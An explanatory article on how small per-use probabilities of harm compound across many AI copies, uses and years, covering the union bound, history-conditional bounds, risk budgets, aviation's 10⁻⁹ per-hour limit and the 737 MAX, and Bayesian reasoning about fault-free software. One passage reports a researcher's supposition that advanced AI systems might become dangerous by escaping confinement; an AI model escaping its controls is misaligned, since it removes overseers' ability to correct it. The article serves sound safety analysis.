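# How small probabilities of harm per use add up across many AI copies, uses and years

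## How small failure probabilities add up

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system often sets a limit on the probability of harm in a single use, such as a conversation, a task or one run of a program. Even if that limit is very small, say one in a million, the probability that at least one use causes harm can be large, because the same system can run in thousands or millions of copies, many times a day, for years. This overall probability depends on the limit, the number of uses, and whether failures in different uses depend on one another.

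An *episode* is one bounded use of a system, such as a conversation, flight, task or run, and may contain many actions. A *harm bound*, written p, is an upper limit on the probability of harm in one episode (or one action), given stated assumptions. *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one harm occurs across all N episodes. Episodes are *independent* if knowing whether one failed does not change the probability that another fails.

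Suppose that a developer certifies a system's probability of harm as at most one in a million per episode, that the true probability equals this limit, and that the episodes are independent. The probability of at least one harm is then 0.1% over a thousand episodes and 63% over a million. Over a billion, harm is almost certain, since the probability of avoiding it is a decimal with more than 400 zeros after the point. A million episodes cause one harm on average, but about 37% of the time they cause none, and about 26% of the time they cause two or more.

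### What a quantitative guarantee is

A well-known proposal for AI safety includes limits of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-stakes AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone cannot supply one. Their guarantee requires three components. A world model gives a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification gives one of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

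The strongest form of the certificate is a proof that no violation can occur within the world model. The definition also allows a weaker form, a "sound upper bound on the probability of violating" the specification, where "sound" means that the true probability is no higher than the verifier's bound. On the proposal's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, a sound bound is at level 9, along with ordinary formal proof. Level 10 adds only the requirement that people be able to read and check the proof themselves.

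The definition doesn't say how long a period of operation the specification covers. If it covered everything that all copies of a system do in ten years, a bound on the probability of violating it would already include every use, and there would be nothing to add up. A bound on one answer or one run requires much less from the world model, which then has to describe only a short piece of the future. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to be able to set limits on the yearly frequency of harmful events of a given size. Someone who has a bound per run and needs a limit per year has to calculate the second from the first.

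### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule, called the *union bound* or Boole's inequality, holds no matter how the events depend on one another. With a harm bound p and N episodes, the aggregate risk is therefore at most Np.

The proof takes two lines. The lecture notes *Axioms of probability* use the trick of cutting overlapping events into pieces that exclude one another, which here comes down to asking in which episode the *first* harm occurs:

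P(at least one harm) = P(first harm in episode 1) + … + P(first harm in episode N)

≤ P(harm in episode 1) + … + P(harm in episode N) ≤ Np.

The first line is an exact sum because only one episode can contain the first harm. The second follows because an episode that contains the first harm contains a harm. Neither line requires independence. Devadas (2026) writes in *Useful Facts and Definitions*, a handout for computer security students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the rule "applies whether the events are independent or not".

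Tsun's *Even More Inequalities*, a chapter of university course notes, gives the example of a teacher who is late on any given day with probability at most 1%. Over a term of 30 classes, the probability of at least one late arrival is at most 30%, whether or not the late days cluster. Over 200 classes the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. If the days were independent and the daily probability were exactly 1%, the probability of at least one late arrival would be 26% over 30 classes and 87% over 200.

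The union bound is nearly exact while Np is small and becomes useless once Np reaches 1. For independent failures, the gap between the bound and the true aggregate risk is about half the square of Np. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) examines the same gap for a planner that divides one limit on risk among many constraints. The gap is zero if violations of different constraints never coincide. In the paper's numerical example, a limit of 1% corresponds to a true failure probability of about 0.99%, a difference that would change very few safety decisions.

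### Bounds that hold whatever has happened before

The figures of 0.1% and 63% came from a different formula. If each episode passes safely with probability 1 − p, and the episodes are independent, all N pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N, so that

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The turning point is at N of about 1/p. Devadas gives the corresponding rule of thumb that a failure is unlikely when p is far below 1/N and likely when p is far above it.

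Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one program. Fortunately the formula survives as an *upper limit* under a weaker one. Call p a *history-conditional bound* if the probability of harm in each episode is at most p whatever has happened in the episodes before it. The chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of conditional steps, then gives

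P(no harm in N episodes) = P(1 safe) × P(2 safe, given 1 safe) × … × P(N safe, given 1 to N − 1 safe) ≥ (1 − p)^N,

because every factor is at least 1 − p. The aggregate risk is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. Earlier episodes may influence later ones in any way they like, provided that they never push the conditional probability of harm above p.

Bounding each episode's probability of harm separately is not enough to justify this formula. Suppose a million copies of a system are each used once, and exactly one copy, nobody knows which, has a corrupted file that makes it cause harm. Each episode then has a one-in-a-million probability of harm, as certified. But the aggregate risk is 100%, which matches the union bound and exceeds the 63% that the formula gives. The history-conditional bound fails because harm in the last episode is certain after 999,999 safe ones.

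*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that make a chain of security decisions with the help of language models, puts both results into a single theorem. The sum of the bounds is valid for any dependence among the errors, and the chain-rule result requires the stronger guarantee that each step's bound holds given survival so far. In control theory the stronger guarantee often comes from covering every possible state. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) starts from a one-step result: from *every* state in a safe region, the system stays in the region at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. In the systems that the paper treats, the past influences the next step only through the present state, so the one-step result holds after any safe history and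 extends by multiplication to k steps. (A separate, small probability remains that the certificate itself is wrong.)

The two kinds of bound are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps. They conclude that a policy proven safe in the model will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This follows if the errors are independent, or if ε limits the probability of error at each step given that the model has been right until then, but they state neither condition. If ε only limits the overall probability of error at each step, the strongest guarantee is 1 − nε. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the first bound is 37% and the second is zero. They present the formula as a very simple example, and the two bounds nearly agree when nε is small, so the slip, if it is one, does little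 harm there but would matter over long deployments.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, are more explicit. They study the software layer between a language model's proposed action and its execution, and prove that this layer can keep a system safe as long as certain assumptions about the model, the sensors and the environment hold. They use ε_t as an upper bound on the probability that some assumption fails at step t, given the entire history, and add up these bounds over the planned number of steps, noting that "No independence is needed". Because each bound is conditional on the history, the product formula would also hold and give a slightly lower figure. They also insist that each ε_t needs external justification, and that a failure frequency copied from one finite experiment is not enough.

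These upper limits don't show that harm will occur, because the true probability may lie far below the harm bound. The 63% at a million episodes is a forecast only for a system whose true failure probability is one in a million per episode. Predicting harm requires a lower bound on the probability. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which studies agents that overlook safety constraints in long exchanges, derives a result from such a bound. If the probability of a violation is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity, after any safe history, then the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. Here n counts only the occasions on which a violation is possible, and these may be few even in a conversation with many turns.

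### The range when nothing is known about dependence

Suppose an analyst knows that each of N episodes fails with probability exactly p and knows nothing about how the failures depend on one another. The aggregate risk then lies somewhere between p and the smaller of 1 and Np. Rules for such ranges were implicit in Boole's work, and Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, derived them explicitly. (If p is only an upper limit on each probability, the lower end of the range drops to zero.)

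Both ends of this range are possible. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which treats chains of AI agents, constructs a case for each from a single random draw. The draw can be pictured as a pointer stopping at a random place on a circle of circumference 1. Each episode has an arc of length p and fails if the pointer stops inside it. If all the arcs cover the same stretch of the circle, all episodes fail together, with probability p. If the arcs are laid end to end, no two episodes fail together, so the aggregate risk is Np until the arcs cover the whole circle, when at least one failure becomes certain.

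For p = one in a million, the range looks like this:

| Episodes | Aggregate risk if all fail together | Aggregate risk if independent | Upper end of the range | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 63% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | practically 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

At small exposures, the probability calculated by assuming independence is almost as high as the union bound, so the bound overstates the risk only slightly unless failures cluster strongly. When they do cluster, assuming independence also overstates the chance of at least one failure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that for redundant components, where harm requires all of them to fail, the same assumption understates the chance of joint failure.

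The last column has a single figure in each row because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. Each episode adds p to the expected number of harms, so N episodes add Np. Dependence doesn't change this average, but it does change how the harms are bunched. For the billion episodes, the average is 1,000 harms. If the episodes are independent, the actual number will almost always be within a hundred or so of 1,000. If they fail together or not at all, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a billion harms and otherwise there are none. A common-cause failure, in which one shared fault affects many copies at once, brings a fleet closer to the second case.

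Aggregate risk alone is a poor way to compare fleets, because it is lowest for the fleet whose copies all fail at the same moment. For harms that simply add up, such as small losses that an insurer repays, the average captures most of what matters. It is much less informative about harms that hospitals or banks could absorb one at a time but not all at once.

Assuming that episodes are independent greatly lowers the bound on the probability of a very large number of harms. Markov's inequality, which Devadas lists among the basic tools, doesn't require independence: the probability that a count reaches some value is at most its average divided by that value. For the billion episodes, the probability of a million or more harms is therefore at most 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.1%. A fleet would reach this figure if its episodes fell into 1,000 groups of a million, each group failed as a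 block with probability one in a million, and no two groups failed together. If the episodes were independent, with the same bound on harm per episode, the Chernoff bound in Devadas's handout would put the probability below e^(−300,000).

### Exposure and the division of a risk budget

*Exposure* is the total number of actions or episodes over which a bound applies. For a fleet of copies,

N = copies × episodes per copy per year × years.

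Anyone who wants to limit the aggregate risk can run the union bound backwards. Let the *risk budget* B be the aggregate risk that a developer or regulator accepts for a stated period. The simplest division gives every episode an equal share:

p ≤ B/N.

If 100,000 copies each handle 1,000 episodes a year for ten years, they handle a billion episodes in total. With a budget of 1% for the whole decade, the bound on harm per episode has to be 0.01 divided by a billion, or one harm per hundred billion episodes. The system certified at one per million has a bound 100,000 times too high. Ten times as many copies or years would make the required bound ten times smaller. If the certificate covers single actions, N has to count actions, so at 20 actions per episode the bound for each action is one twentieth of the bound for an episode.

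*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of AI systems in operation, likewise splits a total failure probability δ equally over three components (datasets, hardware and models) and T time steps, which leaves δ/(3T) for each component at each step. Equal shares are simple but can be wasteful, because some steps or components may need a larger allowance than others. The union bound also allows unequal shares, as long as they sum to no more than δ.

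Since p ≤ B/N comes from the union bound, it keeps the chance of any harm within B however the failures depend on one another. A developer whose bound on p holds whatever happened in earlier uses could use the product formula instead, but in the example this would loosen the limit on p by only half a percent. If all the copies fail together or not at all, p could be as high as 1% within the same budget, but the developer would then be accepting a 1% chance of a billion harms.

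The division also assumes an end date. As Zhong and Zhu note, a constant positive bound per step gives no guarantee over an infinite horizon, because the sum eventually exceeds any budget. But the union bound holds for infinitely many events, as Tsun states, so a finite budget can cover unending operation if the shares shrink fast enough. A 1% budget could be split into 0.5% for the first year, 0.25% for the second, and so on. If the number of episodes per year stayed the same, the bound on the probability of harm per episode would then have to halve every year.

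## Airliners: a limit per flight hour derived from an acceptable number of accidents

Aviation regulators divided a risk budget this way long before anyone proposed it for AI. Under the European and American rules for large airliners, any catastrophic system failure must be "extremely improbable", which the official guidance equates with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. The limit applies to each *failure condition*, meaning an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, such as loss of all pitch control. All the failures or errors that could produce that effect count toward the same limit. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

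### From one accident per million hours to one in a billion

The derivation appears in AMC 25.1309, official guidance published together with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.) Historically, airliners had about one serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems accounted for about 10% of these accidents. EASA considers it reasonable that the systems of a new design should cause accidents no more often than this, so their combined limit is

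10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Nobody could check a design against this total without a numerical analysis of all its systems together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same limit. An appendix to its current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figures to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The Concorde standard set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together, but none for a single condition. Analysing every hazard to show that a design met the total proved onerous, so later British requirements assumed that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The FAA adopted this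 approach in 1982, and the values are still those of the Concorde programme. But the FAA adds that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations" and are for assessing designs, alongside engineering judgment.

### What the division assumes

The count of a hundred is the weakest number in the derivation. If a modern aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they can cause three accidents per ten million hours even though every condition complies. The total also depends on how finely an analyst divides the failures, because two narrow conditions get twice the allowance of one broad one. The FAA also accepts that a calculated value up to three times the limit can count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. In practice, many conditions may be far below the limit, which would lower the total.

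Adding up the conditions is easier to justify, because the union bound holds whether or not they are independent. If each of a hundred conditions has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the probability that at least one occurs in a given hour is at most 10⁻⁷.

The calculation for a single condition usually assumes that failures are independent. Engineers seldom have data on failures as rare as one per billion hours, so they usually reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying the probabilities of two or more failures that would have to coincide. In one of the FAA's examples, a component fails about once per million flight hours, and a hidden failure elsewhere in the system is present with probability 1/1000. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But if one in a hundred failures of the first component has a cause that also produces the second failure, such as a fire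 or a loss of electrical power, the probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the limit.

The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and recommends three kinds of study to look for such common-cause failures. One examines each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. Another follows the effects of outside events such as bird strikes, lightning and burst tyres. The third looks for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance.

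Under an additional, stricter safeguard, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) already told engineers to assume the failure of any single component on any flight, regardless of its probability. The current circular makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it forbids using probabilistic methods to identify them. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy the rule by calculating that one critical part fails only once in a hundred billion hours.

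The limit is also an average. EASA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is predicted to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability for one typical flight by that flight's length in hours. This can understate a risk that exists for only a short part of the flight. A failure that matters only at landing would appear nine times less likely per hour on a nine-hour flight than on a one-hour flight. For such cases, the FAA has applicants divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length.

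An average over a fleet can also hide a few aircraft in a dangerous state. Another of the FAA's examples combines a failure that has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight with a hidden failure that mechanics check for only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, there is a 0.4% chance that the hidden failure is present. The design fails because a separate rule limits the probability of hidden failures in such pairs to 0.1%, even though the pair's combined probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight looks acceptable.

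A companion rule requires that, on an aircraft where the hidden failure has already happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. Like a history-conditional bound, this limit must hold given what has already gone wrong, but only for one hidden failure at a time. It is 10,000 times looser than the limit on the average probability.

### The limit and the accident record

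Airlines make about 40 million flights a year. If each lasted 2.5 hours, the flight time in the FAA's worked example, they would total about 100 million flight hours a year, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The table gives the limits for three classes of failure condition, and the number of times a year that one condition of each class would occur if its probability per flight hour were exactly at the limit on every airliner.

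| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

A single catastrophic condition would thus cause an accident about once in ten years. A hundred such conditions, each of them "extremely improbable", would cause ten accidents a year on average. If those accidents were independent, the chance of a year without one would be about 1 in 22,000.

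At the historical rate used to derive the limit, airliners would now have about a hundred serious accidents a year. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 2024 from all causes, including pilot error and weather. That is fewer than the limit would allow from aircraft systems alone. If systems still cause about a tenth of accidents, they cause fewer than one fatal accident a year, less than a tenth of what the limit allows. This record supports the FAA's view that the results in service remain acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the calculated probabilities are accurate, because maintenance, the skill of crews and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic also prevent accidents.

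A limit per hour also lets the yearly number of accidents grow with traffic. If flight hours worldwide doubled, the same limit would allow 20 accidents a year from system failures instead of ten. The risk to a passenger on one flight would not change, which may be what matters most to that passenger, but the public would notice more crashes in the news. With a risk budget for a fixed period, the limit per hour would have to tighten as traffic grew.

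The FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" comes closer to such a budget. It describes a condition that engineers do not expect even once in the combined service lives of all aircraft of a given type. For a rare aircraft such as Concorde, of which airlines flew only 14, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour easily meets this definition. A successful modern type might have 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and at three times that rate the chance is 59%. The agency's stated objective is broader than the definition, since it is that the condition should not occur on any airliner to which the standard applies. But the agency decides on one type at a time, so each manufacturer only has to show that its own fleet complies.

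### Why testing cannot show such a rate

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. As with independent episodes, the probability that it passes them all is about e^(−np). A tester who wants a system this bad, or worse, to have at most a 5% chance of passing therefore needs

e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

By the *rule of three*, about 3/p trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. The remaining 5% is a *certificate failure probability*, the probability that this guarantee does not hold. It is separate from the probability of harm that the guarantee permits.

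For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the rule requires three billion hours without an occurrence. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours. All the world's airliners together would take about 30 years at the present rate of flying. A single occurrence would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing is no more practical when the limit comes from a risk budget B for a whole deployment of N episodes. The limit per episode is then B/N, so the rule of three requires 3N/B trials without a failure. With a budget of 1%, that is 300 times as many trials as the deployment has episodes. By this method, even an entire service life without a failure would be far too little evidence that the system was safe enough to enter service.

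In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software for very rare failures. A program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with ten thousand copies under test at once, the first failure would take more than a century, on average, to appear. They also considered two alternatives. Engineers could record the times between failures while removing faults from a program, then extrapolate the improvement, but extrapolating as far as 10⁻⁹ would also require far too much testing. Or several teams could write separate versions of the program, and the aircraft could follow the majority. The calculated reliability would then depend on the assumption that the versions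 fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argued no feasible experiment could confirm at the required level.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. Let the observer begin with no preference among possible failure rates, and then watch the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. A failure rate of λ per hour now has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), the probability that such a program would have run so long without failing. Averaging over all rates with these weights gives

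P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. So after 10,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 10,000, and the probability of failure in the next hour is about one in 10,000. The probability of a billion more hours without a failure is about one in 100,000.

An observer who begins with a more favourable belief can end with a stronger conclusion, but nearly all of its strength then comes from that belief rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also looked at other evidence engineers offer, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products and formal proof. They judged that these sources could each add some confidence but, even combined, could not support claims near 10⁻⁹ for complex software.

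This problem is less severe for physical equipment. A component that fails once in 100,000 hours fails often enough for an airline to measure its rate, and an engineer can combine several measured rates into a very small one. This calculated rate is accurate only if the parts fail independently. The FAA concedes that even the measured rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates and asks manufacturers to make conservative allowances for this.

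### Software errors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Software doesn't wear out, and it has no measured rate of breakage to put into such a calculation. If a program contains a fault, every copy contains it, and every copy that receives the same inputs in the same state will produce the same wrong output. Two identical computers therefore protect against a broken circuit but not against a mistake in their program. (A program may also contain no fault at all, a possibility that a failure rate describes badly.)

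EASA distinguishes failures from *development errors*, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation that may cause failures. Engineers can find these errors in simple systems by testing every state. The FAA notes that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

Regulators deal with development errors through *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work, throughout development, to find and correct them. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous the work has to be. DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software, divides software into five levels. Level A is for software whose errors could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E is for software whose errors would have no effect on safety. Developers of level A software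 have to trace the code to written requirements, and show by testing that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own. Manufacturers may also count a system's architecture toward this assurance, for example where two teams have developed parts of the system independently.

None of these levels corresponds to a probability, and DO-178 warns that engineers cannot use a software level as a failure rate. The 10⁻⁹ that a manufacturer calculates is therefore mainly a limit on equipment failures, since the manufacturer assumes that the design is correct. Development errors add a further risk that nobody has quantified. Critics can fairly object that assurance measures the effort put into a program rather than its reliability. Defenders can point to the accident record and the lack of any better test.

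Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, came from a development error of this kind. The aircraft had a new control function, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, so the mistake was in the requirements.

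Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The limit was therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. A sensor failure affects only one aircraft, but every aircraft of the type had the design that turned this failure into a crash. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and regulators around the world then grounded the type.

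After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 telling the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of the time pilots need to respond to them. The FAA did so in a 2024 circular, but it still considers numerical estimates of crew error not feasible. So when a manufacturer relies on pilots to stop a failure from becoming catastrophic, that part of the safety case has no calculated probability either.

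## A fresh chance at each use, or one doubt about the system

The product formula and the rule of three both treat each use of a system as a new chance of harm with the same probability. A small probability can instead express a single doubt about the system as a whole, and the total probability of harm over many uses can then be far lower.

The AI researcher David Krueger illustrated the difference by correcting his own argument. Suppose running one copy of an AI system, which he called SketchyBot, has a 5% chance of destroying the world in a month. Over 60 months, the chance seems to be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Krueger had reasoned this way about long periods and many copies running in parallel. He then noticed that the conclusion depends on what the 5% stands for.

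A small probability of harm may express doubt about what sort of system SketchyBot is. Suppose there is a 95% probability that it is completely safe and a 5% probability that it will destroy the world on its first day. Running it for 60 months then carries a 5% risk, the same as running it for a day, and a thousand copies carry no more risk than one. If the world survives the first day, SketchyBot is safe. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, or doubt. They call randomness that would remain even if they knew the system perfectly *aleatory*, or chance. A real estimate usually mixes the two, so Krueger concluded that he had been overestimating the risk by compounding the whole estimate.

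Several people replied to him. One said that the calculation requires the months to be independent, whatever kind of uncertainty the 5% reflects. Another gave an example in which doubt about a fixed system does compound. In the example, a well-designed system gives a harmful answer to 1% of all possible questions. The system is not random, but a user who cannot tell which questions those are faces a new 1% risk with each new question. After 100 different questions, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Asking the same question again adds no risk if the system always answers it in the same way. The risk compounds because each question tests a different unknown fact, whereas every month with SketchyBot tests the same one.

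A third reply came from someone who keeps computer systems running for a living. In that work, most of the danger comes when engineers first switch on new hardware or new code, and little remains afterwards. If the same is true of AI, we could infer almost nothing about the risk in the sixtieth month from a 5% risk in the first.

Krueger was also advised to estimate the probability that a system *ever* becomes dangerous and to ignore the risk per second. He still thought the rate was useful, because many systems might become dangerous eventually but not soon, people may want to run such systems for limited periods, and a distant risk leaves time to prepare. He also thought it quite likely that advanced systems would be safe at first and then have a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous in each second of operation, for example by escaping confinement.

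### One formula for both

Let π be the probability that a system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let q be its probability of harm per use, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose that the uses would be independent if q were known. Then

P(no harm in n uses) = π + (1 − π) · E[(1 − q)ⁿ],

where E stands for the average over all values that q might have, each weighted by its plausibility. The second term shrinks as n grows, but π stays where it is.

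Pure chance is the case where π is zero and q is known. In the pure-doubt version of SketchyBot, π is 95% and a faulty system fails at once, so the second term is zero. Most real beliefs lie between these two cases. One example is the Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, which has an average of 5% but has about half of its weight below 2.5% and a long tail that reaches much higher values. The table treats each month of running one copy as one use.

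| Belief about the monthly risk | First month | 60 months | 1,000 copies for 60 months | Month 61 of one copy, after 60 safe months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance: exactly 5% | 5% | 95% | practically 100% | 5% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 63% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Pure doubt: 95% safe, 5% certain to fail | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

All three observers would give the same probability of harm for the first month, but their estimates over five years would differ by a factor of 19.

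When all uses share one unknown failure rate with average p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is never more than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance when each use independently has probability p of failure. Uncertainty about the shared rate can only lower this chance, because it concentrates the failures in fewer of the possible cases. The expected number of failures is the same in every row, at 3,000 for a thousand copies over 60 months, provided that a failure doesn't prevent later uses.

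The last column of the table shows the *hazard rate*, the probability of failure in the next month given none so far. In the Beta case it falls from 5% to 0.7%, although no copy becomes safer. The most dangerous systems would probably have failed early, so a system that has survived is probably one of the better ones. An outside observer could not distinguish such a system from one whose risk really is concentrated at the start.

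A record of safe uses is reassuring only about what the uses have in common. In the earlier example, where exactly one of a million copies has a corrupted file, each safe use makes it *more* likely that the bad copy is among the copies not yet used.

### Software that may have no dangerous fault

Researchers in software reliability arrived at the same formula while arguing about how to certify critical programs. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) described a disagreement between people who wanted statistical estimates of how often a program fails and people who wanted convincing evidence that it had no faults, which is what most safety standards try to secure. They pointed out that the probability of a program surviving any number of uses is at least π, the probability that it has no faults, so a claim about faults is also a claim about how likely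 the program is to get through its whole service life without failing.

They compared a reactor's shutdown system, a critical system on a type of airliner and one in a popular car. For each, the table shows the failure probability per use that would make the lifetime risk 10%, based on their figures for the number of uses.

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Failure probability per use for a 10% lifetime risk |
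|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 1 in 570 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million |
| Critical system in a million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion |

By the rule of three, about 1,700 realistic tests without a failure would support the first figure, while the car would need 85 billion such tests. But a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous fault is enough in all three cases, and it would still be enough if the manufacturer sold ten times as many cars.

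Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that 90% confidence that flight software is free of faults could by itself meet the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable". Yet hardly anyone would accept the software if the remaining 10% meant a chance that it would fail on 1% of flights. Bertolino and Strigini mention two real systems with faults this serious. The first Space Shuttle software had a more than 1% chance of a synchronisation error at start-up, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Even a little realistic testing helps guard against such faults.

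Finding a basis for a figure like 90% is much harder. Bertolino and Strigini found such a figure plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for narrow claims backed by formal proof. They gave large products like word processors a negligible chance of being free of defects. To support a number, an assessor would want to know how many similar programs, developed and checked in the same way, had turned out to have no dangerous faults. Hardly anyone was collecting such statistics in 1998, and Strigini and Povyakalo reported 15 years later that the statistics were still not widely available. An old program that never failed may also still have had faults. Strigini and Povyakalo handle this by replacing "no fault" with "a failure probability very close to zero", which makes little difference as long as that probability is tiny compared with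 one over the number of uses.

Machine learning makes the claim even harder to support. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that autonomous vehicles rely on learned components for their core functions and that engineers cannot yet prove such designs correct. Zhao and colleagues place more hope in separate safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because these can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The π in the formula would then come mainly from the monitor.

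### What a safe record adds

After s uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next t uses will also be safe:

P(t more safe uses) = (π + (1 − π) · E[(1 − q)^(s+t)]) / (π + (1 − π) · E[(1 − q)^s]).

An assessor may be able to defend a value for π but will rarely know how q is distributed. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the distribution that gives the worst prediction, and prove that it puts all the probability on a single value of q. That value is intermediate, because a system that fails on most uses would already have failed during the s uses, while one that almost never fails is unlikely to fail in the next t.

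With this value of q, their formula gives the following upper limits on the probability of a failure in the next period.

| Future uses, compared with the safe record | π = 50% | π = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| As many | 17% | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many | 40% | 7.3% |
| Any number | 50% | 10% |

Suppose a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of some critical system. If π is 50%, the chance of another such year is at least 83%. The observer in the previous section, who began with no preference among failure rates, would put it at only 50%. But the safe record matters less over longer future periods, and the minimum chance of avoiding failure falls toward π.

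*Conservative Bayesian inference* assumes the worst about whatever the assessor cannot justify. Choosing a full distribution that looks cautious can be much more optimistic. If an assessor spreads belief evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1, the average is 50%, yet a short run of successes produces great confidence, because most of those probabilities would have caused a failure almost immediately. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found that 99% confidence in the next 46 uses requires 4,602 uses without a failure under the even distribution. When they kept only the probabilities that this distribution gives to three broad ranges, and assumed the worst within each range, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

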